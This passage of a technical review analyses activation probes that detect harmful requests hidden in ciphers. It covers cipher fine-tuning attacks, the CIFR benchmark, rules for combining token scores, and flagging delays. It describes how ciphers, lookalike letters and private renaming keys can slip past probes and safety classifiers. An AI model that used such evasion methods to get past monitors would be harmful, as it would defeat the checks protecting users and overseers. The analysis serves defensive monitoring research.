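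Decoding seems to account for much of the difference in accuracy between models. The researchers examined transcripts from three models and found a correlation of 0.79 between success at decoding and accuracy on the questions. Opus 4.5 could decode four ciphers that Haiku 4.5 couldn't. None of the models had been fine-tuned on these ciphers. If He and colleagues are right about why their probe improved, a probe on Opus 4.5 should detect harm in those four ciphers, while a similar probe on Haiku 4.5 should fail. The study didn't test this prediction, since it measured the models' accuracy and didn't train probes on them.

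### Is undecoded text harmless?

The hypothesis implies that a probe fails only on messages the model can't use. This seems right when the model can't decode any of the message, but it's less clear when the model decodes part of it or when users do some of the decoding themselves.

Models can pick up part of a code without any fine-tuning. In *ICL CIPHERS*, Fang, Mishra and colleagues (2025) gave models prompts containing example problems in which some tokens had been replaced with unrelated ones. In one version, each replacement stood for exactly one original token, so a model could in principle work out the substitutions. In the other, the substitutions weren't reversible. Models did better on the reversible version, and their internal representations showed signs of decoding. The advantage was small, which suggests that the decoding was only partial, but it appeared on all four datasets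 and in all six models.

A message that the model only partly decodes could give a probe a weak signal. Zhang and colleagues found this for light disguises. Replacing letters with lookalikes from other alphabets lowered the AUROC of the probe on Llama Guard from 93.5% to 84.5%. A capable chat model might well answer such a request without difficulty. The worry is therefore that a model could understand a message well enough to answer it, while its activations represent the meaning too faintly, or too differently from plaintext, for the probe to flag it. No measurement rules this out for real ciphers. Zhang and colleagues list nearly all of their ciphers as "unmeasured" and explicitly decline to conclude that the classifiers decoded nothing.

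Even a weak probe signal can be better than the classifier's own verdict. With invisible characters between the letters, the probes detected harmful content in about 8 of every 100 harmful prompts that Llama Guard labeled safe, and in about 7 of every 100 for WildGuard. In these cases, the classifier's activations contained the information, but its output didn't reflect it.

A model can also decode a message after reading it, by working through it letter by letter in its written reasoning. This may account for some of the benefit that Opus 4.6 got from extra thinking. A probe that reads only the prompt could therefore miss a request that the model later decodes. Continuing to score while the model writes solves this problem, because the decoded words will appear among the tokens it produces.

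Detection is harder when users decode the output themselves. Suppose a company wants help planning a secret product without telling its AI provider what the product is. It could rename the factories as kitchens and the parts as ingredients, ask for the fastest order in which to prepare a meal, and then change the names back. The model would give a useful answer without representing what the plan was for, so no probe on its activations could detect the purpose.

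But such a user gets only help that doesn't depend on the real names. If the text reads as a meal plan, the model can schedule the steps, but it can't warn the company that two of its materials react badly with each other. Much of the help that developers most want to prevent, such as specific knowledge of pathogens or toxic chemicals, depends on those names. In contrast, the prompts behind the disguised answers that Cunningham and colleagues describe told the model what the substitute words stood for. The model had to keep track of the real meaning to answer correctly, so a probe at least had something to detect. If the user keeps the key private, the probe has nothing to detect, and the model can contribute only general skills such as planning and arithmetic.

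## Training probes on ciphered examples and testing them on unseen ciphers

He and colleagues trained their probe without any of the ciphers they later tested it on. A developer could instead add ciphered attacks to the probe's training set, but attackers can always invent another cipher, so this helps only if the probe also works on ciphers it wasn't trained on. Youstra and colleagues tested this in *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks*, where their probe flagged between 96.8% and 99.5% of harmful prompts in three ciphers that weren't in its training set. However, every ciphered prompt in their tests was harmful, so a probe that flagged anything in cipher would have done just as well.

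### How the benchmark works

Some AI companies let customers fine-tune a model through an API. The customer uploads examples, and the company trains a private copy of the model on them. A customer can abuse this service by teaching the copy a cipher and then using the cipher to ask for help with something harmful. Each example can look innocent on its own, so screening may find nothing. The company then needs a monitor that works while the copy is in use.

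To compare such monitors, Youstra and colleagues built CIFR, the Cipher Fine-tuning Robustness benchmark. They fine-tuned many copies of Llama-3.1-70B, each on a single dataset. Seven copies learned a cipher and would answer harmful questions written in it. The others learned things an ordinary customer might want, such as general conversation, protein sequence analysis or the subjects of a multiple-choice exam.

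ASCII, keyed Polybius, Walnut50, Walnut51 and Walnut52 encode a message letter by letter. StartSpeak and EndSpeak hide the message at different positions among the words of an innocent-looking poem. The probe's training set included ASCII, Walnut50, Walnut51 and StartSpeak. Walnut52 and EndSpeak were therefore new ciphers from families the probe had trained on, while the researchers count Polybius as a new family.

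Polybius is not very different from ASCII, though. The researchers describe both as substitution ciphers, and both give each letter a fixed number. A cipher that reorders letters, as two of He and colleagues' ciphers do, would have been a better test of a new family. CIFR also leaves out messages hidden in harmless choices of wording. For example, a model could refuse a multiple-choice question with "I refuse" to mean A and "I'm sorry" to mean B.

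The probe is linear and reads a single vector, the activations at layer 32 for the last token of the input. The researchers chose layer 32 because it did marginally better than the others, but most of the middle layers worked about as well. They trained one probe on activations pooled from eight copies of the model, four cipher-tuned and four ordinary. They consider this pooling essential for generalising to new ciphers, since a probe trained on one copy could fit details specific to that copy's activations.

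The harmful test prompts came from AdvBench, a public list of requests that a model should refuse, and the researchers encoded each one in the cipher that the copy had learned. They used different harmful prompts for training and testing, so the probe couldn't succeed by memorising particular requests.

### Results on seven ciphers

Youstra and colleagues compared the probe with three other monitors. The first was OpenAI's moderation filter, a small classifier that reads the text. The second was a Claude Sonnet model from October 2024, instructed to look for harmful content, including content in code. The third, called self-reflection, used the fine-tuned copy itself to judge whether the input was harmful.

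The table gives the share of harmful prompts that each monitor flagged.

| Cipher | In the probe's training set? | Probe | Moderation filter | Claude Sonnet | Self-reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASCII | yes | 100.0% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 99.9% |
| Walnut50 | yes | 100.0% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 99.7% |
| Walnut51 | yes | 100.0% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 99.8% |
| StartSpeak | yes | 100.0% | 0.0% | 45.8% | 87.4% |
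| Walnut52 | no | 96.8% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 99.7% |
| EndSpeak | no | 99.3% | 0.2% | 80.7% | 88.5% |
| Keyed Polybius | no | 99.5% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 99.7% |
| Average of all seven | | 99.4% | 0.0% | 89.5% | 96.4% |
| Average of the unseen three | | 98.5% | 0.1% | 93.6% | 96.0% |

The detection accuracy of over 99% given in the study's abstract is an average across seven ciphers, four of which were in the training set. On the three unseen ciphers, which are the better test of generalisation, the average was 98.5%.

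The probe's lead over Sonnet and self-reflection comes entirely from the two poem ciphers. On the five letter-level ciphers, the probe averaged 99.3%, compared with 100% for Sonnet and 99.8% for self-reflection. On EndSpeak, the probe missed 0.7% of harmful prompts, while self-reflection missed 11.5% and Sonnet missed 19.3%. Self-reflection missed these prompts even though the copy had learned the cipher and would answer questions in it. The copy's activations may have contained information that its verdict didn't reflect, as Zhang and colleagues found for some lightly disguised prompts.

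The probe did worst on Walnut52, which should have been the easiest of the unseen ciphers because the probe had trained on two others that differ from it only in the random table. It missed 3.2% of prompts in Walnut52 and only 0.5% in Polybius, so its accuracy didn't track how similar a new cipher was to the ones it had trained on. Perhaps the Walnut52 copy learned its cipher less well, or its activations differed from the others' for some reason unrelated to the cipher.

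Sonnet's perfect scores on letter-level ciphers probably don't mean that it decoded the messages. Its instructions included an example of encoded text labelled unsafe, while all the safe examples were in plain English. The characters in the encoded example were separated by vertical bars, much like those in the benchmark's Walnut texts. Sonnet was also instructed to mark anything doubtful as unsafe. It could follow these instructions perfectly by rejecting anything that looked like code. This strategy would fail only on the poems, which don't look like code, and Sonnet's scores fit that pattern exactly.

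### The missing harmless messages

The same problem affects the probe. CIFR has no harmless prompts in cipher and doesn't test harmless use of the cipher-tuned copies. Youstra and colleagues made this choice deliberately and describe harmless use of such a copy as "undefined" in their evaluation.

The published procedure for training the probe lacks a control that could have reduced the problem. It takes harmful examples only from cipher-tuned copies of the model and harmless examples only from ordinary copies. Every harmful example is therefore in cipher and comes from a copy that has learned to answer harmful questions, while no harmless example has either property. Nothing in the procedure makes the probe detect harm rather than one of these two properties.

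A probe could therefore get a perfect score on ciphered prompts in at least two ways without detecting harm. It could detect that a prompt was in cipher, or that the copy of the model reading it had been fine-tuned on a cipher. In the second case, a greeting in plain English might also get a high score. The second possibility would explain why the probe did well on unseen ciphers as different as a poem and a string of digits. The copies that read them had all gone through the same kind of training, which may have left a similar trace in their activations.

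Some results count against the simplest version of this explanation, that the probe flags every strange string of letters. Protein sequences are long strings of letters that resemble code, and the probe scored 100% on one protein test and 99.9% on another. But it had trained on protein examples labelled harmless, so these scores show only that it learned to distinguish protein sequences from the ciphers.

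The tests on ordinary copies are further evidence that the probe doesn't only detect ciphers. According to the benchmark's description, each ordinary copy was also tested on some harmful prompts from AdvBench. The moderation filter's results suggest that these prompts counted towards the published scores. The filter scored only 66–79% on six of the seven test sets for ordinary copies, including those about proteins. It is unlikely to have flagged a third of harmless protein questions, so it probably lost most of those points by missing harmful prompts. The probe scored at least 99.6% on the same sets. If they did contain harmful plaintext, the probe must have flagged most of it, which a pure cipher detector wouldn't do.

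How much this matters depends on the training set. If it contained no harmful plaintext, as the published procedure implies, the probe must have learned something about harm from ciphered examples and applied it to plain English, which would be impressive. But the researchers also report results for a probe trained on plaintext alone, which requires harmful plaintext, so the published procedure is probably incomplete. A probe trained on both ciphered and plaintext harmful examples could learn to flag harmful plaintext and everything in cipher, and it would then do very well on CIFR.

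A probe that responds to the decoded message could still be using shortcuts. *False Sense of Security* (2025) found that probes for malicious prompts relied mainly on the format of the instructions and on trigger words. Probes trained with harmless examples from the Dolly dataset were 99–100% accurate on four sets of malicious prompts, including AdvBench, but only 18–37% accurate on cleaned versions that controlled for these patterns. CIFR's ciphered tests also use AdvBench prompts as their harmful content. After a copy decodes one, its activations may represent the same format and trigger words. Keeping the training and test prompts separate doesn't remove cues that the whole collection shares.

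A probe that flags all ciphered text could still be useful to a company that offers fine-tuning. A customer who has secretly taught a model a cipher is suspicious whatever the first message says. The probe would flag few honest customers, though it might flag some who had trained a model on a company's internal codes or an unusual file format. It would be much less useful for a general chat service, where people ask about Base64 strings in their software or solve cipher puzzles for fun.

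The missing test would take little extra work because the researchers had already encoded harmless requests while building the benchmark. Giving similar requests to the cipher-tuned copies would show whether the probe scores them lower than harmful requests in the same cipher. Asking the same copies questions in plain English would show whether the probe is detecting the copies' training.

### A hundred directions that separate the classes

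Youstra and colleagues also asked how many different linear probes could separate their two classes. They trained a probe, removed the information along its weight vector w from every activation vector h, and trained another probe on what was left. In its standard form, the removal step is

$$h' = h - \frac{w^\top h}{w^\top w}\,w$$

After this step, the old probe gives every example the same score, so the new probe has to use a direction at right angles to the old one's. The researchers repeated this 500 times. The AUROC stayed almost perfect for about the first 100 directions and remained better than guessing until about the 300th.

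They conclude that harm occupies a many-dimensional region of the model's activations and warn that a single probe could miss harmful content that lies along other directions. They contrast this with earlier research, which found that a single direction controls whether a model refuses.

The result doesn't require a hundred different aspects of harm. Suppose a model had only two activations, and both averaged 1 for harmful examples and −1 for harmless ones. Within each class, the activations have independent noise, with a standard deviation of 0.1 for the first and 0.2 for the second. The best linear probe weights the first activation four times as heavily because it is less noisy, so w = (4, 1). Its scores average 5 for harmful examples and −5 for harmless ones, with a standard deviation of about 0.45 within each class.

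Removing this direction leaves only the perpendicular direction, (−1, 4). Scores along it average 3 for one class and −3 for the other, with a standard deviation of about 0.81. The averages are more than seven standard deviations apart, so the second probe also separates the classes almost perfectly, even though the classes differ only by a single shift in their averages. This happens because the first probe balanced the size of the difference against the noise, so its weights didn't point exactly along the shift, and removing its direction left part of the shift behind.

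The two classes are therefore very far apart in the model's activations, since a hundred directions separate them well. If one class is in cipher and comes from copies with different training, those differences could easily explain the distance, because both could affect a large share of the activations. Harm itself could also be represented that widely. Repeating the procedure on harmful and harmless messages in the same cipher, all from the same copy, would help show which explanation is right. If most of the hundred directions stopped working, they were mostly detecting the cipher or the copy.

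The researchers added multiples of the directions to the model's activations while it answered questions. Large additions made the model comply with a plain English request for help breaking into a computer, while its answer to a harmless question about security stayed much the same. The researchers interpret this as evidence that the directions causally influence the model's behaviour.

The sample answers suggest a less specific effect. Along the first direction, the model refused after small additions and began to comply after large ones, whether positive or negative. A direction that represented harm should have opposite effects when added and subtracted. Along the second direction, the largest positive addition made the model repeat itself about a hacked online forum. Large changes may simply disrupt the computation that leads to a refusal. A comparison with random directions of the same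 length would help test this.

### Is training on plaintext enough?

The researchers also trained the probe on plaintext, then added ASCII, Walnut50, Walnut51 and StartSpeak to its training set one at a time. Adding ASCII improved the probe greatly, and the later ciphers helped less. They conclude that training on plaintext alone is not enough. This appears to conflict with the results of He and colleagues, whose probe reached AUROCs of 97–99% without training on any of the test ciphers. *Trojan-Speak* supports He and colleagues. It reports that a probe trained only on plaintext reached AUROCs of 97–99% on ciphered inputs once the model could decode them.

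The disagreement may be smaller than it sounds. The accuracy axis in Youstra and colleagues' chart of the staged results starts at 93%, so the probe trained on plaintext alone presumably scored at least that. Youstra and colleagues don't specify the test set behind the chart. If all the test prompts were in cipher, the plaintext probe caught more than nine in ten, which is nearly a success. If most were ordinary questions, it could have done far worse on the ciphers. For example, if ciphered prompts made up a tenth of the test set, a probe that missed half of them and classified everything else correctly would still have an accuracy of 95%.

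The improvement from adding ASCII has two plausible explanations. Learning a cipher may change how a model represents harm, and a few ciphered examples may be enough for the probe to adjust. Alternatively, the probe may have learned to treat all ciphered text as harmful, because every ciphered example in its training set was harmful. The researchers' interpretation, that "the model quickly adapts to the concept of ciphers", is compatible with either explanation. Adding harmless ciphered examples at each stage would have distinguished between the two.

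The two studies also used different metrics, which alone could explain all of their disagreement. CIFR reports accuracy, which depends on a fixed threshold, while the other study reports AUROC, which depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose a probe gives harmful plaintext a logit of about 2 and harmless plaintext about −3, with a threshold of 0. If ciphering a message lowers its logit by 3, harmful messages now score −1 and harmless ones −6. The AUROC on ciphered messages is still 100%, but the probe catches none of the harmful ones. Lowering the threshold to −2 would fix this without retraining, but the developer would need ciphered examples to know that.

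The probes also read different activations. Youstra and colleagues used one token at one layer, so their probe depends on the model representing the decoded meaning there. He and colleagues used every layer and combined scores from many tokens, so their probe could detect the decoded meaning in more places. Their conversations were also much longer, averaging about 3,000 tokens, while an AdvBench prompt is usually a single sentence. A long ciphered conversation may contain enough evidence for a probe trained on plaintext to detect harm, even if that probe would often fail on the last token of a short request.

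Differences in fine-tuning may also matter. He et al. taught their models each cipher with ordinary conversations, while the cipher-tuned copies in CIFR also learned to answer harmful questions. A probe trained on plaintext might partly detect that the model is about to refuse, because the model usually refuses harmful requests in plaintext. This signal could be weak or absent in a copy that has learned to comply. The copy's activations could still represent the harmful meaning, but the probe's weights would fit them less well.

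The disguised attacks in He and colleagues' training set may also have helped their probe. But the probe in *Trojan-Speak* was trained on unencoded text and reached a similar AUROC, so disguised training examples don't seem necessary for a good ranking. They may still help keep the scores of disguised attacks above a fixed threshold. Model size probably doesn't explain the difference in results, since CIFR used the larger model.

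Of these differences, the choice of measure is the easiest to check. Youstra and colleagues could calculate their plaintext-only probe's AUROC on harmful and harmless messages in the same cipher. A high AUROC would mean that plaintext training is enough to rank ciphered messages correctly, and the remaining problem would be where to set the threshold. If the AUROC were low, the cause would more likely be the activations the probe reads or the copies' training on harmful answers.

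## Combining token scores while a response is being written

The probe that Youstra and colleagues tested reads a single token at the end of a prompt, so it produces only one score. A probe that monitors a response produces a new logit for every token, often thousands in total, and the monitor has to combine them into a decision to stop or continue. The rule for combining them can make a large difference. On biology conversations, He and colleagues raised the log-space AUROC of a linear probe on Llama-3.1-8B from 65.4% to 82.2% by changing how they combined token scores during training.

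### One label for a whole exchange

Each training label covers a whole exchange. A "harmful" label means the exchange contains harmful content somewhere, but it doesn't identify which tokens are harmful. A monitor that runs while the response is being written must judge the exchange at every token, using only the text so far.

Suppose two conversations open with the same harmless questions about bacteria, and then only one moves on to weapons. If the probe has to predict the conversation's label at every token, the shared opening appears in training once labeled harmful (1) and once labeled harmless (0), with identical activations. The loss on the pair is −ln p − ln(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability of harm, and it is lowest at p = 50%. Training would therefore push the probe toward a score of 50% on an opening that contains nothing harmful. Cunningham and colleagues describe this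 problem in Constitutional Classifiers++ and designed their training loss to avoid it.

Streaming also makes false alarms permanent. A flag stops the response even if the score would have fallen again a sentence later. The verdict therefore depends on the highest value the running score reaches, whatever rule produces that score.

### Means, maxima and weighted averages

The simplest rule averages the logits of all T tokens:

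$$\bar z = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} z_t$$

A stray high score on one token has little effect on this average, but so does a short harmful passage in a long text. Cunningham and colleagues, in their work on representation re-use, found that a probe with this rule did worse than even the smallest separate classifier they trained, which used about 0.6% as much compute as the guarded model.

Taking the highest single logit detects a harmful passage anywhere in the text, but one misleading token is enough to cause a false alarm.

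In this example, two texts have eight tokens each and the threshold is 0. The harmless text contains one alarming word and has logits −3, −3, −3, 6, −3, −3, −3, −3. The harmful text contains four moderately suspicious tokens in a row and has logits −3, −3, 2, 2, 2, 2, −3, −3.

| Rule | Harmless text | Harmful text | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest single token | 6 | 2 | false alarm |
| Mean of all tokens | −1.88 | −0.5 | harm missed |
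| Softmax-weighted average | 5.99 | 1.97 | false alarm |
| Exponential moving average, highest value | 1.69 | 1.73 | false alarm |
| Highest mean of four tokens in a row | −0.75 | 2 | both correct |

Lowering the threshold to −1 would make the mean work in this case, but not in general. Another 24 harmless tokens at −3 would lower the harmful text's mean to −2.38, below that of the short harmless text. The window works here because it is about as long as the harmful passage and longer than the spike. It would wrongly flag harmless text with a spike of 12, which raises the window mean to 0.75, and it would miss a single harmful token with a logit of 2.

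The softmax rule is a weighted average in which tokens with higher logits get much more weight:

$$\bar z = \sum_{t=1}^{T} w_t z_t, \qquad w_t = \frac{e^{z_t}}{\sum_{s=1}^{T} e^{z_s}}$$

In the harmless text, the spike gets 99.9% of the weight, so the result is nearly equal to the maximum. An attention probe uses the same formula but takes the weights from a second set of learned scores, m, with w proportional to e^m. A token can therefore get the most weight without having the highest logit.

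A monitor can compute the averages used by mean, softmax and attention probes for the text so far, although He and colleagues write that these probes need the whole exchange before they can make a prediction. Their description matches how developers usually train and use the probes. For an attention probe, the monitor needs only running totals of the weights and the weighted logits. Kramár and colleagues describe a way to run attention probes with little computation as tokens arrive.

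The exponential moving average (EMA) mixes each new score s with the previous average, and the highest average becomes the verdict:

$$\text{EMA}_t = \alpha s_t + (1-\alpha)\,\text{EMA}_{t-1}, \qquad \text{score} = \max_t \text{EMA}_t$$

Cunningham and colleagues used this rule to fix the mean's weakness on long prompts. They still trained the probe on means and changed only how they scored new text. They set α to 0.5, which gives the last four tokens about 94% of the weight.

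They averaged probabilities instead of logits, which limits how much a spike can raise the average. A probability can't exceed 1, so with α at 0.5 one token can add at most 0.5. The example texts score 0.52 and 0.83 with probabilities, much further apart than the 1.69 and 1.73 they score with logits. Kramár and colleagues' formula for the same rule averages logits, which may have contributed to the false alarms they found.

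### Very long prompts

Kramár and colleagues tested these rules on extremely long prompts, made by surrounding short requests with code from software repositories. The harmless prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. Most of the probes had been trained only on short prompts, because training on long ones cost 22 times as much.

| Rule | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
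| Mean | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| EMA, highest value | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Attention | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention, trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| MultiMax | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| Highest rolling attention-weighted mean | 3.0% | 1.2% |

The mean fails because the many low-scoring tokens dilute the few high-scoring ones. If 1,000 tokens in a 900,000-token prompt have a logit of 2 and the rest have −3, the mean is −2.99.

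Attention weights are of limited help in long prompts, because the weights of the other tokens add up. Suppose one crucial token has an attention score of 8 and every other token has 0. The crucial token's weight is e⁸, or about 2,981, and each other token's is 1. In a prompt of 5,000 tokens, the crucial token gets 37% of the total weight, but in a prompt of 900,000 it gets 0.3%. The paper says it moved away from attention weighting because the method "suffers from overtriggering on long contexts", but its results show the opposite problem, with no false alarms and most attacks missed.

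Rules that take a maximum over individual tokens avoid dilution, but every extra token is another chance of a false alarm. If each token independently had a one-in-a-million chance of crossing the threshold, a harmless prompt of 900,000 tokens would have a 59% chance of triggering the probe. MultiMax scores tokens in several learned ways and adds up the highest score from each. A version with 20 sets of scores flagged 82% of the long harmless prompts.

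The rule that Kramár and colleagues selected takes an attention-weighted average within each window of ten tokens, then the highest of these averages:

$$\text{score} = \max_t \frac{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} e^{m_j} z_j}{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} e^{m_j}}$$

The crucial token in the example above is now weighted against only nine others, so it gets 99.7% of the weight however long the prompt is. But a single token can also dominate a window when it shouldn't, so this rule protects less against spikes than a plain window mean does.

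The selected probe missed slightly more long attacks than the attention probe trained on long prompts, but took much less compute to train. However, Kramár and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the selected probe and their other best designs. They tested only prompts and didn't study whether any of the rules could stop a response partway through.

### Training on sixteen-token windows

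For Constitutional Classifiers++, Cunningham and colleagues changed the training so that the probe learns to make predictions throughout a response. They first average the logits over the last M = 16 tokens:

$$\bar z_t = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=0}^{M-1} z_{t-k}$$

Each window then has its own loss ℓ, the same one as for an ordinary probe, and the total gives more weight to windows with high scores:

$$L = \sum_t w_t\,\ell\big(y,\sigma(\bar z_t)\big), \qquad w_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t/\tau}}{\sum_s e^{\bar z_s/\tau}}$$

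The temperature τ controls how much more weight higher-scoring windows get. At τ = 1, the value the researchers used, a window with a logit of 2 has 148 times the weight of a window with a logit of −3. A harmless opening to a harmful conversation can therefore keep its low score with almost no penalty during training. In a harmless conversation, the highest-scoring windows get the most weight, so training concentrates on the windows most likely to cause false alarms.

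In the eight-token example, the harmful text has five windows of four tokens, with means of −0.5, 0.75, 2, 0.75 and −0.5. The window that covers the whole harmful passage gets 58% of the weight, and the first and last windows get about 5% each. This method requires every window with substantial weight to be classified correctly by itself, whereas the softmax rule averages logits before computing one loss.

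The researchers tested smoothing and weighting on the same red-team exchanges they used to compare numbers of layers. The most attacks got through with neither change, fewer with either one, and the fewest with both. Windows of about 16 tokens worked better than much shorter or longer ones.

They also tried training on the highest probability reached so far (the running maximum), which matches how a streaming monitor works. This did worse than the softmax-weighted loss. They note that only the highest-scoring position then affects the weights in a training step, which can make learning difficult. Moving gradually from ordinary probabilities to the running maximum also did worse.

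The researchers trained the probe with a sixteen-token window but replaced it with an exponential moving average (EMA) when the probe is in use, because an EMA needs to store only one number instead of the last 16 scores. They didn't try training with an EMA.

### Requiring more than one window

He and colleagues call the method above SWiM, for sliding-window mean, and argue that its softmax weights let the probe rely on a single window that contains a few telling words. Their replacement, Top-K, averages the K = 8 highest window scores and computes one loss from the result:

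$$z_{\text{seq}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{t\in\text{top }K} \bar z_t$$

They then add a penalty for uneven scores. Each window gets a weight p, which is larger when its score is higher, and the penalty V is the weighted variance of the scores around their weighted mean μ:

$$p_t = \sigma(\bar z_t/2), \qquad \mu=\frac{\sum_t p_t\bar z_t}{\sum_t p_t}, \qquad V = \frac{\sum_t p_t(\bar z_t-\mu)^2}{\sum_t p_t}$$

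The training loss includes 0.01 × V only for harmless exchanges. A harmful conversation may well have separate suspicious passages with ordinary text between them, and the researchers found that penalising this pattern could make detection worse. The complete method, called SC-TopK, is the probe they used in the cipher experiment.

The penalty is small compared with the main loss. With windows of four tokens, V for the harmless text in the example is about 0.46, which adds 0.005 to the loss, while the main loss would be about 0.39 with K = 2. Still, the penalty improved log-space AUROC in biology on all three models, as this table shows.

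| Training rule | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest rolling attention-weighted mean | 56.5% | 55.2% | 73.2% |
| SWiM | 65.4% | 60.9% | 70.5% |
| SWiM with penalty | 69.0% | 63.2% | 72.8% |
| Top-K | 78.8% | 77.7% | 82.9% |
| Top-K with penalty (SC-TopK) | 82.2% | 80.5% | 84.6% |

These figures average the easier and harder biology test sets, and most of the improvement comes from the harder one. On Gemma, SC-TopK beat SWiM by only one point on the easy set, 95.2% to 94.2%. The averages imply that on the hard set SWiM scored about 47% and SC-TopK 74%. On Llama, the rolling attention rule had the lowest score on the hard set, 19.6%, although it scored 93.4% on the easy set. The version of the rule that He and colleagues tested has one set of attention weights, while Kramár and colleagues used ten, so the original might do better.

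The gains were much smaller in chemistry. On Llama, SWiM scored 78.9%, Top-K 81.0% and SC-TopK 81.7%, with standard deviations of one to three points across runs. On general high-stakes conversations, which averaged about 300 tokens instead of 3,000, SC-TopK beat SWiM by about a point or less.

Top-K may not work for the reason He and colleagues give. They describe it as requiring several windows to support a prediction, but the windows overlap. A new window ends at every token, so eight consecutive windows cover only 23 tokens, and a single token belongs to up to 16 windows. If one token's score is high enough to lift one window above the threshold, it can therefore lift twice as many windows as the rule needs.

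The softmax probe's results also don't fit the explanation that Top-K helps by limiting the influence of isolated spikes. Softmax gives a single token even more influence than SWiM does, so it should have done worse on the hard biology set. Instead, it was the best of the probes other than SC-TopK on Llama, with 53.5%, and nearly matched SC-TopK on Gemma, with 73.1% against 74.0%. Top-K clearly helped in biology, but probably not only for this reason.

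### What an encoding does to the windows

An encoding changes how much text fits in a window. In the ASCII cipher that He and colleagues used, underscores separate the character codes. If each code and each underscore is one token, a window of 16 tokens covers only eight characters, compared with about a dozen words usually in plain English.

The scores may also become more uneven. The model might recognise a harmful word only at its last letter, so a four-token word could have logits of −3, −3, −3 and 2. Any four-token window over a series of such words has a mean of −1.75, which is lower than the −0.75 of the harmless text with the spike. No threshold on the window mean could therefore catch the harmful words without also flagging the harmless text. A rule that lets single tokens dominate would still give the harmful words a score near 2.

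If encodings have this effect, rules that average over short windows should lose more performance than softmax does. The table shows the AUROC of four probes after the model learned each cipher.

| Cipher | Softmax | Attention | SWiM | SC-TopK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASCII | 98.0% | 97.8% | 96.5% | 98.0% |
| Fibonacci reordering | 98.6% | 98.9% | 98.2% | 98.8% |
| Polybius | 96.6% | 96.5% | 96.5% | 97.1% |
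| Adjacent swaps | 98.8% | 98.7% | 98.9% | 98.9% |
| WALNUT50 | 98.7% | 98.8% | 97.8% | 98.7% |

The results for SWiM partly fit this prediction. It trails softmax most on ASCII, which adds the most characters. The 1.5-point gap there means that SWiM scored the harmless example above the harmful one in about 35 of every 1,000 pairs, compared with about 20 for softmax.

But SC-TopK uses the same 16-token windows and did as well as softmax in ASCII. SWiM's second-largest gap was in WALNUT50, which doesn't change the number of characters, although scrambled words may still break into more tokens. He and colleagues don't report how much these figures vary between runs, so some of the differences could be noise. They also didn't test whether SWiM's window covers too little text. They could do so by repeating the ASCII experiment with windows of 64 or 128 tokens, which should bring SWiM closer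 to softmax if window length is the problem.

A short window may be less limiting than its length in characters suggests, because a token's activations also contain information from earlier tokens. Once the model has decoded a request, the activations at every later token may reflect it. A 16-token window covering only eight characters of new text would then average 16 scores that each reflect the whole request so far.

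Windows might work less well on ciphers that hide a message in a poem, because only some of the words carry the message and most of the words in a window would be harmless. None of the five ciphers in the table works this way, and Youstra and colleagues' probe doesn't use windows.

The whole-sequence mean has one advantage with encoded text, because an encoding that makes every word four times as long doesn't change the harmful part's share of the text. If a user encodes only the harmful part this way, its share grows.

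Rules that accumulate risk are more sensitive to length. *TRACE* (2026) describes a monitor in which a small neural network reads the activations and gives each token a risk q between 0 and 1. It combines the risks as

$$R_t = 1-\prod_{i=1}^{t}(1-q_i)$$

This total can never fall. If every harmless token had a risk of 0.1%, the total would reach 50% after about 700 tokens. If an encoding used four times as many tokens for the same text, the total would reach 50% in a quarter as many words, unless the risk per token also fell.

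### How much text gets out before a flag

Most of the delay comes from waiting for enough evidence, because the probe's computation adds almost none. *Safety Beyond the Interface* reports that its probes ran in less than a millisecond, while generation typically took 50 to 500 milliseconds.

Suppose the logit has been steady at −3 and jumps to 2 when harmful content begins, with a threshold of 0. An EMA with α = 0.5 crosses the threshold at the second harmful token, and one with α = 0.1 crosses at the ninth. In their method section, He and colleagues apply an EMA with α = 0.1 to scores that are already averages over 16 tokens, which would cross only at the eighteenth token, after roughly a dozen English words. Detection became less accurate as they increased α from 0.1, the slowest setting they tried, to 0.7.

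Most tests of detection don't measure this delay. When Cunningham and colleagues evaluated their probe, they counted an attack as stopped if the monitor flagged it at any point in the response. A flag on the last sentence counted as much as one on the first word, even though a user reading along would already have most of the answer. They acknowledge that this may underestimate how often attacks succeed.

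To measure the delay, someone has to mark where the harmful content begins. *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) points out that labels for whole responses don't contain this information. It adds that a monitor can look effective by reacting to a harmful question before the response contains anything harmful. Its benchmark therefore includes responses that start with a long safe passage, such as background information or a disclaimer, to test whether the monitor flags them before the harmful content begins.

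Labels that mark where the harm begins also seem to make monitors faster. *Run One, Get Two* (2026) tested ToRA, a cheap monitor for models that run on a user's own computer, on 813 unsafe responses. At a threshold that allowed false alarms on 5% of safe responses, ToRA detected 83.6% of the unsafe ones, with a median delay of 5 tokens. A version trained without these labels detected 85.0%, but its median delay was 25 tokens. The researchers trained that version only once, so the exact difference is uncertain. The probes in Constitutional Classifiers++ and in He and colleagues' study also had no such labels.

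A stricter limit on false alarms increases the delay too. When the limit dropped from 5% to 1%, ToRA's median delay rose from 5 tokens to about 8. For Qwen3Guard-Stream, a separate classifier designed for streaming, the delay rose from 7 to 17, partly because it requires two unsafe tokens in a row.

A monitor can stop a response too early, so a short delay isn't always a good sign. For *NExT-Guard* (2026), human annotators marked the first explicitly harmful token in 300 responses. Two monitors trained on token-level labels, one of them a version of Qwen3Guard-Stream, tended to stop responses before that token. The paper's own monitor stopped them at about that token on average. But the paper compared the overall distributions of stopping points, so its monitor could still have been early on some responses and late on others.

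None of these studies reports delays for responses written in cipher. If the delay stayed at 18 tokens, a user would receive only nine characters of an ASCII-coded answer before the flag. If the probe instead needed a dozen decoded words, as it would in plain English, the delay would be about 140 tokens. A service could hold back the most recent tokens until the monitor had scored enough text after them, but users would wait longer for every response, and a buffer long enough for plain English might be too short for an encoded answer.

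## False alarms and the choice of threshold

A service can only use a threshold that rarely flags harmless exchanges, and a probe with a high AUROC can still miss most attacks at such a threshold.

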